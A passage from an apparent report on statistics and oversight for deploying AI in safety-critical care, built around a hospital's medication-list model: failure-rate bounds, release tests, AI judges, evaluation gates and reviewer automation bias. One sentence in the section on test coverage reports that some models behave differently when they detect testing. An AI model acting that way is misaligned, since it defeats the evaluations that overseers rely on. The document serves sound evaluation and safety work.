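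Notice helps most when people can refuse. The hospital could easily let patients refuse, because its doctors can still write a list by hand. But refusing might not be the safer choice. If pharmacists catch 90% of the model's lethal errors, the manual process carries about three times the risk for an average patient, but may be much safer for a patient on methotrexate. The hospital would therefore have to give patients both error rates and tell them if they belong to a group for which the comparison differs. It would also need another safeguard for patients who are too ill to choose.

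## How much testing shows that a critical failure is rare

Supporters of a hard stop need tests that will find a critical failure if the system is prone to one. Those who prefer to weigh expected harm also need a reliable failure rate to estimate that harm. An official who signs off on the remaining risk relies on the same figures. All three positions therefore depend on how much a test of affordable size can reveal about rare errors.

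### The chance of a clean test

Suppose a share *p* of the model's drafts contain a potentially lethal error, and the hospital tests *n* drafts chosen at random. Each draft has a probability of 1 − *p* of being free of such errors. If the drafts are independent, the chance that all of them are is:

$$P(\text{clean test}) = (1-p)^n$$

| True rate of lethal errors | 100 cases | 300 cases | 3,000 cases |
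|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 5% | Almost 0% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 74% | 5% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 97% | 74% |

If 1% of drafts had a critical failure, a test of 300 drafts would find none only 5% of the time, so a manager who sees that result can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. But if the rate were 0.1%, the test would find none 74% of the time, so the same result does little to distinguish 0.1% from zero.

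To get an upper bound with 95% confidence, the hospital finds the rate at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. 300 clean cases show only that the rate is below about 1%. It takes 2,995 clean cases to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, and about 30,000 to show that it is below 1 in 10,000.

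The upper bound on the critical failure rate stays above zero, however many cases are tested without a critical failure. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) therefore proposes a separate limit for each kind of critical error, such as a wrong amount or a wrong currency. A document type qualifies for automatic processing only if the upper bound for each kind of error is within its limit.

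### What two failures in 300 show

The hospital's test had 2 failures in 300, so its failure rate needs an interval instead of a single bound. The standard method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, excludes true rates that would make the observed count surprising. With a 95% interval, there would be a 2.5% chance of two or more failures if the true rate were at the lower end, and a 2.5% chance of two or fewer if it were at the upper end. The hospital's interval runs from about 0.08% to 2.4%.

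| | Lower end | Observed rate | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts with a lethal error | 0.08% | 0.67% | 2.4% |
| Such drafts a year | 8 | 67 | 239 |
| Errors reaching patients if pharmacists catch 90% | 1 | 7 | 24 |

The manual process's 20 errors a year fall inside the last row's range, so even if pharmacists do catch nine in ten errors, the test can't rule out that the new workflow is worse. If the hospital tested another 300 drafts and found two more lethal errors, the upper end would fall to 1.7% of drafts, or about 17 errors a year after review, which is fewer than the manual process's 20.

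Published tests can also be too small to measure failure rates precisely. *PresenceBench* (2026), an evaluation of how language models adapt to a user's state, found 13 safety failures in 360 cases, or 3.6%, with an interval from 1.9% to 6.1%. One version of the system failed 6 of 72 cases and another failed 1 of 72, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Comparing the failure rates of two versions takes far more cases than putting an upper limit on the failure rate of one. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes about 3,700 cases for each version. A hospital that halved its model's error rate would probably not be able to tell from a 300-case retest.

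Under Kaur's method, a single failure can also be evidence for a lower failure rate, a result that supporters of weighing may like. Suppose a tester runs 520 cases to find out whether the failure rate is 1% or 0.5%. A test with no failures favours the lower rate by about 14 to 1. A test with one failure still favours it by about 7 to 1, because the tester would expect about five failures at the higher rate.

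A supporter of a hard stop can reply that the failure rate isn't all that matters. Kaur agrees that a reproduced failure shows the system is capable of it, which no clean test could have ruled out. It also gives engineers something to diagnose. The two sides would still disagree about whether the capability alone should block deployment, and more testing won't settle that.

### What counts as a case

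The arithmetic assumes that the cases are independent. If the hospital's 300 drafts came from 30 doctors with ten patients each, drafts based on the same doctor's notes might fail together. Statisticians allow for this with a design effect:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here *m* is the number of cases in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between cases in the same group. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the 300 drafts provide about as much information as 158 independent ones. Kaur recommends this formula only as an approximation and prefers to model the correlation directly when it is large.

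The failure rate also depends on whether failures are counted by prompt or by response. Kaur discusses Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful results on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and scored all 1,640, but counted failures by prompt. Users receive individual responses, and the published figures aren't enough to calculate the failure rate per response.

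A language model can also give different answers to the same input. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested whether a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, refused harmful requests. A single run disagreed with the majority of 20 runs on about 7.5% of prompts, and using three runs reduced that to about 5%. The hospital could therefore find a lethal error by rerunning a draft that had passed. To estimate the overall rate, it should still use most of its tests on new patients, because ten drafts for one patient are little help in estimating the error rate for others.

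### Two ways to pass by luck

A hard stop that requires "no lethal errors in the test" also needs to specify a minimum number of cases. If the true rate of lethal errors is 0.1%, a test of 100 cases finds none 90% of the time, but a test of 3,000 cases finds none only 5% of the time. Without a minimum, a team is more likely to pass if it tests fewer cases, so the rule discourages careful testing.

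The other way is to keep trying. Suppose the true rate is 1% and the hospital tests 100 new cases after each revision. If the revisions do nothing, each test still has a 37% chance of coming out clean. The chance of at least one clean result in three attempts is:

$$1-(1-0.99^{100})^3 \approx 75\%$$

With five attempts it is about 90%. A team could honestly believe that its third revision had worked when it had only been lucky.

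This would be a false pass, a go decision for a system that is unfit or worse than the one it replaces. Any revise-and-retest procedure, including MERCI Cards, carries this risk, because each retest raises the chance of passing by luck unless the team makes its thresholds stricter to compensate.

### Fixed sample sizes and zero-acceptance plans

A team can avoid testing too few cases by first choosing the failure rate it will tolerate, then working out how many cases it needs. For example, if the standard is no lethal errors in 299 cases, a system with a true rate of 1% or more has less than a 5% chance of meeting it. Quality inspectors call this a zero-acceptance plan.

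Inspectors also call the chance of accepting a bad batch the consumer's risk. *Plans for acceptance sampling by attributes when observations are destructive* (2025) explains that the international standard ISO 2859-2 limits this risk for the whole batch, including the tested items. The limit doesn't cover the items left after destructive testing, which are the ones the customer receives. The hospital's test drafts won't go to patients either, so its bound has to apply to future lists.

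A zero-acceptance plan often rejects good systems. A system with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of a 1% limit, fails a 299-case plan about a quarter of the time. Plans that allow a few failures reject fewer good systems but need more cases. *CORE-RL* (2026), on testing the control policies of simulated robots, gives the number of cases needed to show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence. The last column adds how often a system with a true failure rate of 1% would pass.

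| Failures allowed | Cases needed | Chance that a system with a 1% rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 64% |
| 1 | 77 | 82% |
| 2 | 105 | 91% |

All three plans give the same protection against approving a bad system. Someone who cares only about the rate of critical failures would choose the third if cases were easy to test. A supporter of a hard stop can't choose it, because it would approve a system that had just failed critically twice. They therefore have to accept that more good systems will fail the test.

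The hospital can decide in advance how many attempts it will allow and divide the 5% risk among them. With three attempts and a 1% limit, each test would need 408 new cases without a critical failure, instead of 299. A system that fails critically in 1% of cases would then have about a 5% chance of passing at least one of the three tests, even if the revisions don't improve it.

### A release test that allows repeated looks

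A team can't always say in advance how many times it will look at the evidence. In *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, Cho and Sun (2026) propose a test that stays valid however often the team looks. They designed it for workflows in which an AI system writes an answer, an automatic checker scores it, and the system revises it until something triggers release. This repeated scoring gives a wrong answer many chances to get a high score by luck.

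The method has three steps:

1. Before deployment, the team collects wrong answers that nevertheless scored well. Cho and Sun call these hard negatives.
2. The team compares each new score with this pool. If *n* is the size of the pool and *k* of its answers scored at least as high, the result is *p* = (1 + *k*) / (*n* + 1). A small *p* means that few known failures looked this good.
3. The test converts each *p* into a multiplier, which is above 1 for a small *p* and below 1 for a large one. It multiplies these together, starting from 1, and releases the answer when the total reaches 1/*α*, where *α* is the tolerated chance of a false release.

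If the workflow can't solve the task, the total doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it *ever* reaches 1/*α* is then at most *α*. With *α* at 10%, the total has to reach 10.

Cho and Sun tried this on Python programming tasks. A model wrote ten successive programs for each task, and the release rule used the results of 30 tests while 70 others were withheld. The model wrote at least one correct program for 148 of the tasks and none for the other 30, so any release on those 30 was an error.

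| Release rule | False releases on the 30 unsolved tasks | Releases on the 148 solved tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Always-valid test, *α* = 10% | 0 (0%) | 77% |
| Release when the model seems confident | 23 (77%) | 78% |
| Release when the score is high and stable | 7 (23%) | 93% |

In one task, a wrong program passed about 97% of the visible tests at all ten steps. Many known failures had scored equally well, so the total rose only to 5.5 and the test never released the program. In another task, correct programs kept getting perfect scores, and the total passed 10 at the seventh step. No single score could have justified release at that level, because 24 of the 170 hard negatives also had perfect scores. The always-valid test took longer to release solved tasks, averaging about six steps compared with about two for the other rules.

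A sample of 30 is small. Even with no false releases, the formula for a clean test gives an upper bound of about 9.5% on the false release rate, just below the method's guaranteed limit of 10%. The guarantee holds only if failures in use don't tend to score higher than the failures in the pool, and small violations of this condition add up with every step.

This test is used to decide when to release single outputs, but the hospital could adapt its principle to decide about a whole system. To rule out a lethal error rate of 1% or more, the hospital could start with a total of 1, multiply it by 0.999/0.99 for each clean draft and by 0.1 for each lethal one, and pass the model if the total reached 20. This would take 332 clean drafts in a row, 33 more than the fixed plan requires, but the hospital could check the total after every draft. One lethal error would add about 250 drafts to the test,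 if the hospital's rules allowed it to continue. A revised model would start again from 1, and the hospital would still have to divide the 5% among its attempts.

### How reliable AI judges are

The larger the test, the more the hospital will want an AI judge to read the drafts instead of pharmacists. Zeloni and colleagues used RAGBench, a public benchmark of questions, retrieved documents and answers, to test two AI judges for their AGO gate. Both judges scored the same 1,200 answers, 100 from each of 12 datasets, on whether each answer stuck to the documents.

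The measure was AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the judge scores a randomly chosen good answer higher than a randomly chosen bad one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1. The cheaper judge, GPT-4.1 nano, got 0.603 (95% interval 0.570 to 0.634), and GPT-4o got 0.783 (0.756 to 0.807).

Every score from the cheaper judge had the right format and came with a plausible explanation, so its output didn't show how weak it was. Zeloni and colleagues found this out only by comparing its scores with reference labels. They also tried other pass marks, but none made the judge useful.

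The better judge's results varied widely by subject. The last column below is the correlation between its pass-or-fail verdicts and the labels, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Dataset | AUROC of GPT-4o | Correlation at the pass mark in use |
|---|---|---|
| Legal contracts | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Product manuals | 0.63 | 0.04 |
| Biomedical research | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Web search questions | 0.86 | 0.62 |
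| Questions written by experts | 0.88 | 0.57 |

With 100 answers per dataset, some of this variation is chance. The reference labels came from language models that the benchmark's creators had calibrated against people. Both judges are old by the standards of late 2026, so current models may well do better. But a hospital can't assume a judge that works on web searches will also work on medication lists.

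The information a judge sees matters as much as the choice of model. Ghafouri's study of planted clinical errors measured how much more often a judge flagged a faulty record than its correct version. When judges saw only the final answer, the difference was about zero for errors that left the answer unchanged, yet the judges flagged 56% of correct records. When they also saw the full sequence of actions and the responses from the patient database, the difference rose to 0.75. A hospital's judge would therefore need the patient's record as well as the draft.

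Even then, the judges could miss dangerous errors. MedGemma missed four of nine tenfold overdoses. All the judges struggled with answers that misreported a value from the record, and they sometimes passed the record even though their own explanations noted the contradiction. Using six judges together helped only a little, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

False alarms become a bigger problem as real errors become rarer. Ghafouri estimates that if 1% of records were faulty, only a quarter of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026), about 21 AI judges in use at the education company MagicSchool, warns that even with a false alarm rate of 1%, false alarms can outnumber real failures and overwhelm the people who check the warnings. The company made its judges less sensitive and used a set of severe failures to check that they still caught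 the worst cases.

A test that finds no errors is also weaker evidence if the judge can miss some. If the judge catches 85% of lethal errors and pharmacists check the cases it flags, the hospital needs 351 clean cases instead of 299 to show a rate below 1%. If it catches only half, the hospital needs about 600. Using the judge may still be cheaper than having pharmacists read every case, provided the hospital has measured the judge's catch rate on errors like those in its own workflow.

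### False passes in AGO's simulated gates

In their other experiment, Zeloni and colleagues tested the part of AGO that compares a new version with the old one. They used simulated results, so they knew which version was better. The old version passed 80% to 90% of cases, depending on the type. The new version's true pass rate was five percentage points lower, the same, or five points higher. They simulated each situation 1,000 times for each of five test sizes, from 20 to 200 cases.

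A naive gate approved the new version if its observed pass rate was no more than three points below the old one's. AGO instead calculates the probability that the new version is truly worse by more than three points:

$$\rho = P(p_{\text{new}} < p_{\text{old}} - 0.03 \mid \text{data})$$

In the stricter of two settings, AGO blocks the new version if *ρ* is at least 0.8, sends it for human review if *ρ* is at least 0.4 but below 0.8, and otherwise promotes it.

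| Cases | Worse version promoted: naive / AGO | Unchanged version held back: naive / AGO | Better version promoted: naive / AGO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 42% / 33% | 40% / 49% | 77% / 72% |
| 100 | 38% / 30% | 23% / 30% | 98% / 96% |
| 200 | 29% / 22% | 18% / 24% | 99.8% / 99.4% |

Across all five sizes, AGO wrongly passed 22% to 35% of the worse versions, while the naive gate wrongly passed 29% to 42%. But AGO also promoted slightly fewer of the better versions and held back 24% to 49% of the unchanged ones. Each unchanged version it held back would take up a consultant's time.

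The improvement is modest. Even with 200 cases, AGO promoted more than a fifth of the versions that had become five points worse. That test measured ordinary quality and had dozens of failures to count. A gate that often misses a drop from 85% to 80% has almost no chance of detecting a rise in lethal errors from 0.2% to 0.4%.

### Decisions that depend on a small change

AGO's results also depended heavily on the review threshold. When Zeloni and colleagues raised it from 0.4 to 0.5 on the same simulated data, the false pass rate rose to between 30% and 44%, which at some test sizes was no better than the naive gate's rate.

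The hospital's decision could also depend on a single draft, perhaps one with an error whose severity two pharmacists disagree about. If the limit were 0.5% of drafts, the workflow would fail with two lethal errors in 300 drafts and pass with one. Yet the 95% interval for the lethal-error rate with one error, from about 0.01% to 1.8%, overlaps most of the interval with two.

A report can show how close a verdict was by stating how far each threshold could move before the verdict changed. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026), an evaluation of a model that chooses between options, reports these margins for its own pass-or-fail tests. One result passed by a tenth of a percentage point, and the paper advises readers to treat verdicts that close as unsettled.

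*EnterpriseVal* (2026) proposes that the business owner, the model's owner and a risk team agree on two thresholds before they see the results. One is the minimum for any use, and the other is the level at which the organisation can expand use without extra controls. If the confidence interval includes both thresholds, the team collects more data instead of giving a verdict.

The hospital could set its outer limit at 2% of drafts, the rate at which the new workflow would match the manual process if pharmacists caught 90% of errors. Its inner limit could be 0.2%, the rate at which the new workflow would match the manual process even if no one reviewed the drafts. The interval from 0.08% to 2.4% includes both limits, so under this rule the hospital should test more drafts before deciding.

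### Test sets with extra hard cases

Choosing the cases carefully can greatly reduce the testing needed. In the earlier example of oversight policies, 80% of the model's lethal errors occurred in the 30% of drafts that included a high-risk drug. At the observed overall rate, a random sample of 300 drafts would miss the problem about 13% of the time, compared with less than 1% for a sample of 300 high-risk drafts. Enriched tests like this suit a hard stop well because the test only has to find the failure.

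Weighing needs one more step, because an enriched test exaggerates the overall rate. Suppose the hospital tests 200 high-risk drafts and finds four lethal errors, then tests 100 others and finds none. The raw rate is 4 in 300, or 1.3%. Weighted by the real mix of patients, it is:

$$0.3 \times 2\% + 0.7 \times 0\% = 0.6\%$$

AGO weights results by the composition of the test set unless the team supplies other weights, such as shares of real traffic, and its report includes the weights used. But reweighting can't compensate for testing too few ordinary cases. Zero failures in 100 such cases is compatible with a failure rate of almost 3%, and ordinary drafts are 70% of the hospital's work. If the pharmacists are wrong about which drugs cause trouble, the enriched test will have oversampled the wrong drugs.

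### Failures too rare to count

To show with the usual 95% confidence that a failure happens no more than once in 100,000 cases, a test would need to run about 300,000 cases without a failure. Kaur argues that for failures this rare, organisations should stop asking for larger benchmarks, admit that failure-free results can't show that the system is safe, and identify the other evidence they are relying on.

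Developers may also be able to estimate the rate of a failure that they have made rarer by training a model further. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) mathematically reverse the effect of that training until the failure becomes common, measure its rate there, and extrapolate back to the trained model. With about 1,000 labelled outputs per measurement, they estimated rates down to about 1 in 100,000. Of their 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting.

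An estimate accurate to within a factor of three would be good enough for many decisions, but not for the hospital's, because 7 errors a year would be acceptable and 21 would not. The method also needs the probabilities that both versions of the model assign to every possible next word fragment, which a hospital renting a model is unlikely to have. Reichherzer and colleagues tested the method only on one small model writing short pieces of code.

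*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce a bad output, then uses the highest of these probabilities to predict how the risk will grow when many more people use the system. The forecast assumes that future queries will resemble the test queries.

### From the test set to the ward

Every calculation so far bounds the failure rate only for cases like those in the test. Kaur shows that a clean test puts no bound on the failure rate in use unless something links the two rates, because the failures could all be in cases that the test left out.

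Such gaps are common. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with about 9,000 queries from real chatbot users. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. That is to be expected of prompts meant to imitate attackers, and Kaur had no large collection of real attacks for comparison. Some models also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, which would make a test with no failures weaker evidence that failures are rare.

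In medicine, the gap can come from how patients are selected. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* argues that researchers have measured how models handle patients chosen for a study, but not people who arrive frightened and unable to describe what is wrong. In the study of Kenyan clinics, nearly a third of the model's harmful recommendations left out a critical possible diagnosis. A test that scores only what a model wrote could easily miss such an omission.

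The hospital can narrow the gap by stating what its test covers. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes that regulators and developers publicly set the tolerated failure rate and the range of inputs before certifying a system. They would then have to document any kinds of input the certificate doesn't cover. If the hospital's 300 cases included no children or dialysis patients, the result wouldn't apply to those groups, and the hospital could keep the manual process for them.

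### What evidence would settle the hospital's case

Comparing finished lists from the two processes would give the most direct evidence. But if the manual process has a lethal error in 0.2% of lists and the new workflow in 0.067%, the hospital would need roughly 9,000 lists from each, or nearly two years of patients, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

It is cheaper to measure the parts separately. The hospital needs the model's error rate, the share of errors that pharmacists catch and the manual error rate. The catch rate has a large effect on how much testing the model needs:

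| Share of lethal errors caught | Highest draft error rate that matches the manual process | Clean drafts needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.2% | 1,497 |
| 50% | 0.4% | 748 |
| 90% | 2% | 149 |
| 95% | 4% | 74 |

A hospital that had proved a 90% catch rate could therefore use a fairly small test, while one with no evidence about its pharmacists would need ten times as many clean drafts. These figures treat the manual rate as exact, but it is uncertain. If the 20 errors a year are a single year's count, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 31 a year because of chance alone. The same pharmacists should score manual lists and AI drafts without knowing which is which.

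The drafts should come from the hospital's own patients. *MetaRoute-Bench* (2026), on systems that route tasks between AI models, recommends replaying past cases first and then running the new system in shadow mode, where it processes live cases but nobody acts on its output. Both would suit the hospital. Replaying three months of discharges would produce about 2,500 drafts without putting anyone at risk, and shadow mode would show how well the model works on records that doctors are still editing.

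Before the replay, the hospital would write down which errors count as lethal, the highest rate of lethal errors it will tolerate, the number of drafts and the number of attempts. If the upper bound on the measured rate were below that limit for each group of patients, supporters of weighing would have the rate they need. Supporters of a hard stop would still object to any lethal draft found in the replay. Neither the replay nor shadow mode would measure how many errors the pharmacists catch in ordinary work, and the required number of clean drafts depends heavily on that number.

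## Whether human review or a limited pilot can justify deployment

The case for deploying the hospital's model depends on pharmacists catching its errors. Without their review, about 67 patients a year would go home with a potentially lethal medication list, compared with 20 under the manual process, so nobody weighing harms would choose the model. Supporters of weighing expect reviewers to catch most of these errors and a pilot to reveal whatever the tests missed. Supporters of a hard stop expect reviewers to get used to good drafts and check less carefully, and they expect a small pilot to end without incident whether or not the system is safe. An official who signs for the remaining risk also needs to know which side is right, because they accept responsibility for every error the reviewers miss.

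### Two equally accurate systems that needed different amounts of review

Chatrath and colleagues tested READY, their method for choosing an oversight policy, on audits of patient records. In each case, an AI system received a patient's record and a question, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It answered yes, no or one of two kinds of "indeterminate", and stated its confidence as a percentage. The researchers ran 16 systems on 750 cases and compared the answers with reference verdicts.

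Under the oversight policy, the hospital would accept a system's verdict without review if the system's confidence reached a cut-off, and would otherwise send the case to a clinician. The researchers split the cases at random into two halves of 375. On the first half, they chose the cut-off for each system that sent the fewest cases to review while keeping at least 81% of final verdicts correct. This was five points above the real target of 76%, to allow for luck. They then froze each cut-off and tested it against the real target on the second half, as READY requires. Across a range of targets, 95% of the policies qualified with the five-point margin, but only 46% would have qualified without it.

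OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more review:

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts with no review (first half) | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Correct verdicts in the 50% of cases with the highest confidence (first half) | 79.2% | 83.7% |
| Cases sent to review (second half) | 39.2% | 29.6% |
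| Estimated correct verdicts after review (second half) | 82.8% | 85.6% |

The difference comes from how well each system's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The policy sends the least confident verdicts to review first. If many of those are right, clinicians spend their time confirming them while wrong verdicts go through unread. A correct verdict had a 68% chance of carrying higher confidence than an incorrect one for Sonnet 5, and a 60% chance for GPT-5.4. Random confidence scores would give 50%.

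The effect shows up in the final score. If *r* is the share of cases sent to review, *a* the accuracy of the accepted verdicts and *h* the accuracy of the reviewed ones, the overall reliability is:

$$R = (1-r)\,a + r\,h$$

On the second half, about 84% of Sonnet 5's accepted verdicts were correct, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4, so Sonnet 5 could pass with fewer reviews.

Comparing models at a single target can mislead. Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiniMax M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was the better guide to whether its answers were correct. But Qwen needed review of 61.9% of cases, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax, because its nearest available cut-off overshot the target by 11 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro used so few confidence levels that it could meet the target only if a clinician reviewed every case.

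### Right answers reached the wrong way

The first analysis counted a verdict as a success if it matched the reference. Chatrath and colleagues then also counted a run as a failure if it had a disqualifying process defect, a serious fault in how the system carried out the audit. In the kidney example, a system is supposed to find the right baseline test result, check the right time window and apply the clinical definition, but it can skip these steps and still guess correctly.

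Such defects occurred in 21.9% of the 12,000 runs. Counting them as failures lowered the systems' accuracy by 4.5 to 13.1 percentage points. The average share of cases needing review, across all systems and targets, rose from 53.0% to 69.8%. At the 76% target, GPT-5.4 needed review in 46.9% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 41.6%, so the gap between them roughly halved. The paper's results show that both still qualified under this stricter definition, although its text calls them undeployable. Two other Gemini models went from needing review in about 38% of cases to needing it in all of them.

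How much review the hospital needs depends on what it counts as a failure. If a draft copies a dose from the wrong patient's record and the dose happens to be correct, the draft would pass a check of the final list, but the same fault could kill the next patient.

### The reviewers in the study were an assumption

No clinician reviewed these cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that 90% of the reviewed cases would end with a correct verdict, and they say that every result depends on this assumption. When they lowered the figure to 80% and chose new cut-offs, clinicians would have to review 68.8% of GPT-5.4's cases and 41.6% of Sonnet 5's. Nine of the 16 systems could then qualify only by sending every case to a clinician.

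The assumption that clinicians would get 90% of the reviewed verdicts right is also demanding. Roughly half of the verdicts that Sonnet 5's policy sent to review were already correct, so clinicians would have to fix almost eight in ten of the wrong ones without overturning any of the correct ones. The reviewed cases would also tend to be harder, since the policy selects those where the AI's confidence is lowest.

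A 76% target allows almost a quarter of the final verdicts to be wrong and treats every wrong verdict alike, so meeting it doesn't show whether critical failures are rare. The policy accepted 264 of Sonnet 5's verdicts without review because the system was confident, and about 43 of them were wrong. If one of those errors had been dangerous, nobody would have seen it. An organisation worried about critical failures would have to add READY's optional limit on severe losses, or choose cases for review by what could go wrong as well as by the AI's confidence. The hospital could, for instance, send every draft that includes methotrexate to a pharmacist, however confident the model was.

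### Nurses misled by an early-warning tool

An experiment by Morey, Rayo and Woods, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025, suggests that a reviewer's accuracy isn't a fixed number that a hospital can use in a formula. TDAI, an Ohio State University institute to which two of the researchers belong, describes it as one of the largest experiments of its kind in *Setting New Standards for Human–AI Teaming in Safety-Critical Settings* (2025).

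In their own account, AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), the researchers explain that 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases. They rated from 1 to 10 how concerned they were about each patient. A good performance meant high concern for patients who were heading for an emergency and low concern for the others. The nurses worked with four set-ups:

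- no AI help
- an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention
- AI annotations that highlighted relevant data in the patient's vital signs
- both the prediction and the annotations

Nurses did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, but 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. A fall of 100% appears to mean that nurses no longer rated emergencies as more worrying than other cases, and a larger fall that they rated emergencies as less worrying. Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference, so showing nurses the relevant data didn't protect them from misleading predictions.

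Nurses working alone easily handled many of the cases that the AI got wrong. When they worked with the AI, its mistakes cancelled out their strengths because they didn't reliably recognise when it was wrong. The researchers found no sign that the nurses were being lazy or had knowingly left the decision to the AI. Testing the nurses and the AI separately would have wrongly suggested that each would cover for the other's weaknesses.

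The sizes of these effects don't apply to a hospital ward, because nearly all the participants were students and the results describe the best and worst predictions rather than an ordinary day's mix. The researchers also developed the testing method they recommend. But the direction of the effects matters for the hospital, which assumes in its calculation that the pharmacist checks the draft independently. A pharmacist who reads a confident draft before forming an opinion may be less likely to notice a wrong dose than one who starts from the patient's record.

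Other trials of such tools had better results. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* describes a study of CONCERN, an early-warning system that also works with nurses. The system shortened the average hospital stay by more than half a day and lowered the risk of sepsis by 7.5%. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a tool that is usually right can help patients overall and still make things much worse in the few cases where it is wrong.

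### How many errors reviewers catch

Several recent studies examine tasks closer to the pharmacist's. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave primary-care doctors AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, and some of the drafts contained errors. The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates, and 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe. On average, they missed the errors in two thirds of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*.

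Training in AI doesn't seem to be enough to stop reviewers from relying on wrong AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) tested AI-trained doctors who could choose whether to consult the AI. According to Patel, who writes a newsletter on medical AI, doctors who saw advice with errors planted in three of six cases averaged 73.3% diagnostic accuracy, compared with 84.9% for those who saw error-free advice. If the whole difference came from the three faulty cases, accuracy in those cases fell by about 23 percentage points.

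Experience only partly protects reviewers from accepting wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

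There is good evidence on the other side too. In a randomised trial reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (2026), cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of an AI system's responses. With cardiologists overseeing it, they usually identified the hallucinations, and the assessments had fewer errors overall. (The 6.5% is the cardiologists' own count, so it leaves out any that they failed to notice, and they often described the ones they found as mild.)

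*For the record* (2026), a review of voice technology in medical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. This 88% reduction is close to the 90% the hospital hopes for. The paper also says that omissions may be especially hard to spot, because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there.

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (2025) is the study closest to the hospital's case. In 50 AI-written drafts, the researchers found six omissions and one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Six doctors worked with the draft containing the invention. Five removed it, and the least experienced left it in. With so few doctors, the true catch rate for an error like this could be anywhere from about 36% to almost 100%.

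Applying each of these rates to the hospital's 67 dangerous drafts gives very different results:

| Type of error | Share that reviewers corrected or resisted | Lethal errors reaching the hospital's patients each year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Speech-recognition errors in medical notes | 88% | 8 |
| An invented procedure in a discharge note | 83% | 11 |
| Wrong suggestions to very experienced radiologists | 46% | 36 |
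| Faulty replies to patients' messages | About 33% | 44 |
| Wrong suggestions to inexperienced radiologists | 20% | 53 |

The new workflow matches the manual process at a catch rate of 70%, and published results fall well above and well below that rate. If the hospital's pharmacists catch 60% of lethal errors instead of 90%, about 27 a year reach patients instead of 7. The decision then changes from go to stop, even though the model and its test results are the same.

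Some of the variation probably comes from how easy the errors were to notice. A doctor who has just treated a patient knows that there was no splint, but a wrong sentence in a message can be plausible enough to miss. The frequency of errors may also matter, because someone who finds mistakes in most speech-recognition notes will expect one in the next. At the hospital, only about one draft in 150 has a lethal error, so there's an even chance that a pharmacist's first hundred drafts contain none. None of the experiments with planted errors used a rate nearly that low, so they may overstate how many errors reviewers would catch after weeks of good drafts.

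### Testing the pharmacists

The hospital can't safely assume that its pharmacists would catch errors at the rate found in any of these studies, but it can measure their rate by planting lethal errors in drafts and counting how many they find. Thirty planted errors would be enough for a useful test. If the pharmacists caught at least 26, the hospital could be 95% confident that their true catch rate was above 70%. Pharmacists with a true catch rate of 90% would have about an 82% chance of catching that many.

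The planted errors should resemble those the model makes, including omissions, and should be rare. At one error in every 50 drafts, the hospital would need 1,500 drafts to plant 30, or nearly two months of discharges. A second pharmacist who knows where the errors are would have to remove any that the first one missed before a list reached a patient. The hospital would also need to test enough different pharmacists, including those on night and weekend shifts, because giving all 30 errors to its best pharmacist would measure only that person's skill.

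This would also be a sensible way for federal agencies to carry out an existing duty. The Office of Management and Budget requires them to train and assess the people who operate high-impact AI, but it doesn't set a minimum share of errors that those people must catch. An agency could therefore meet the requirement with an online course and a quiz.

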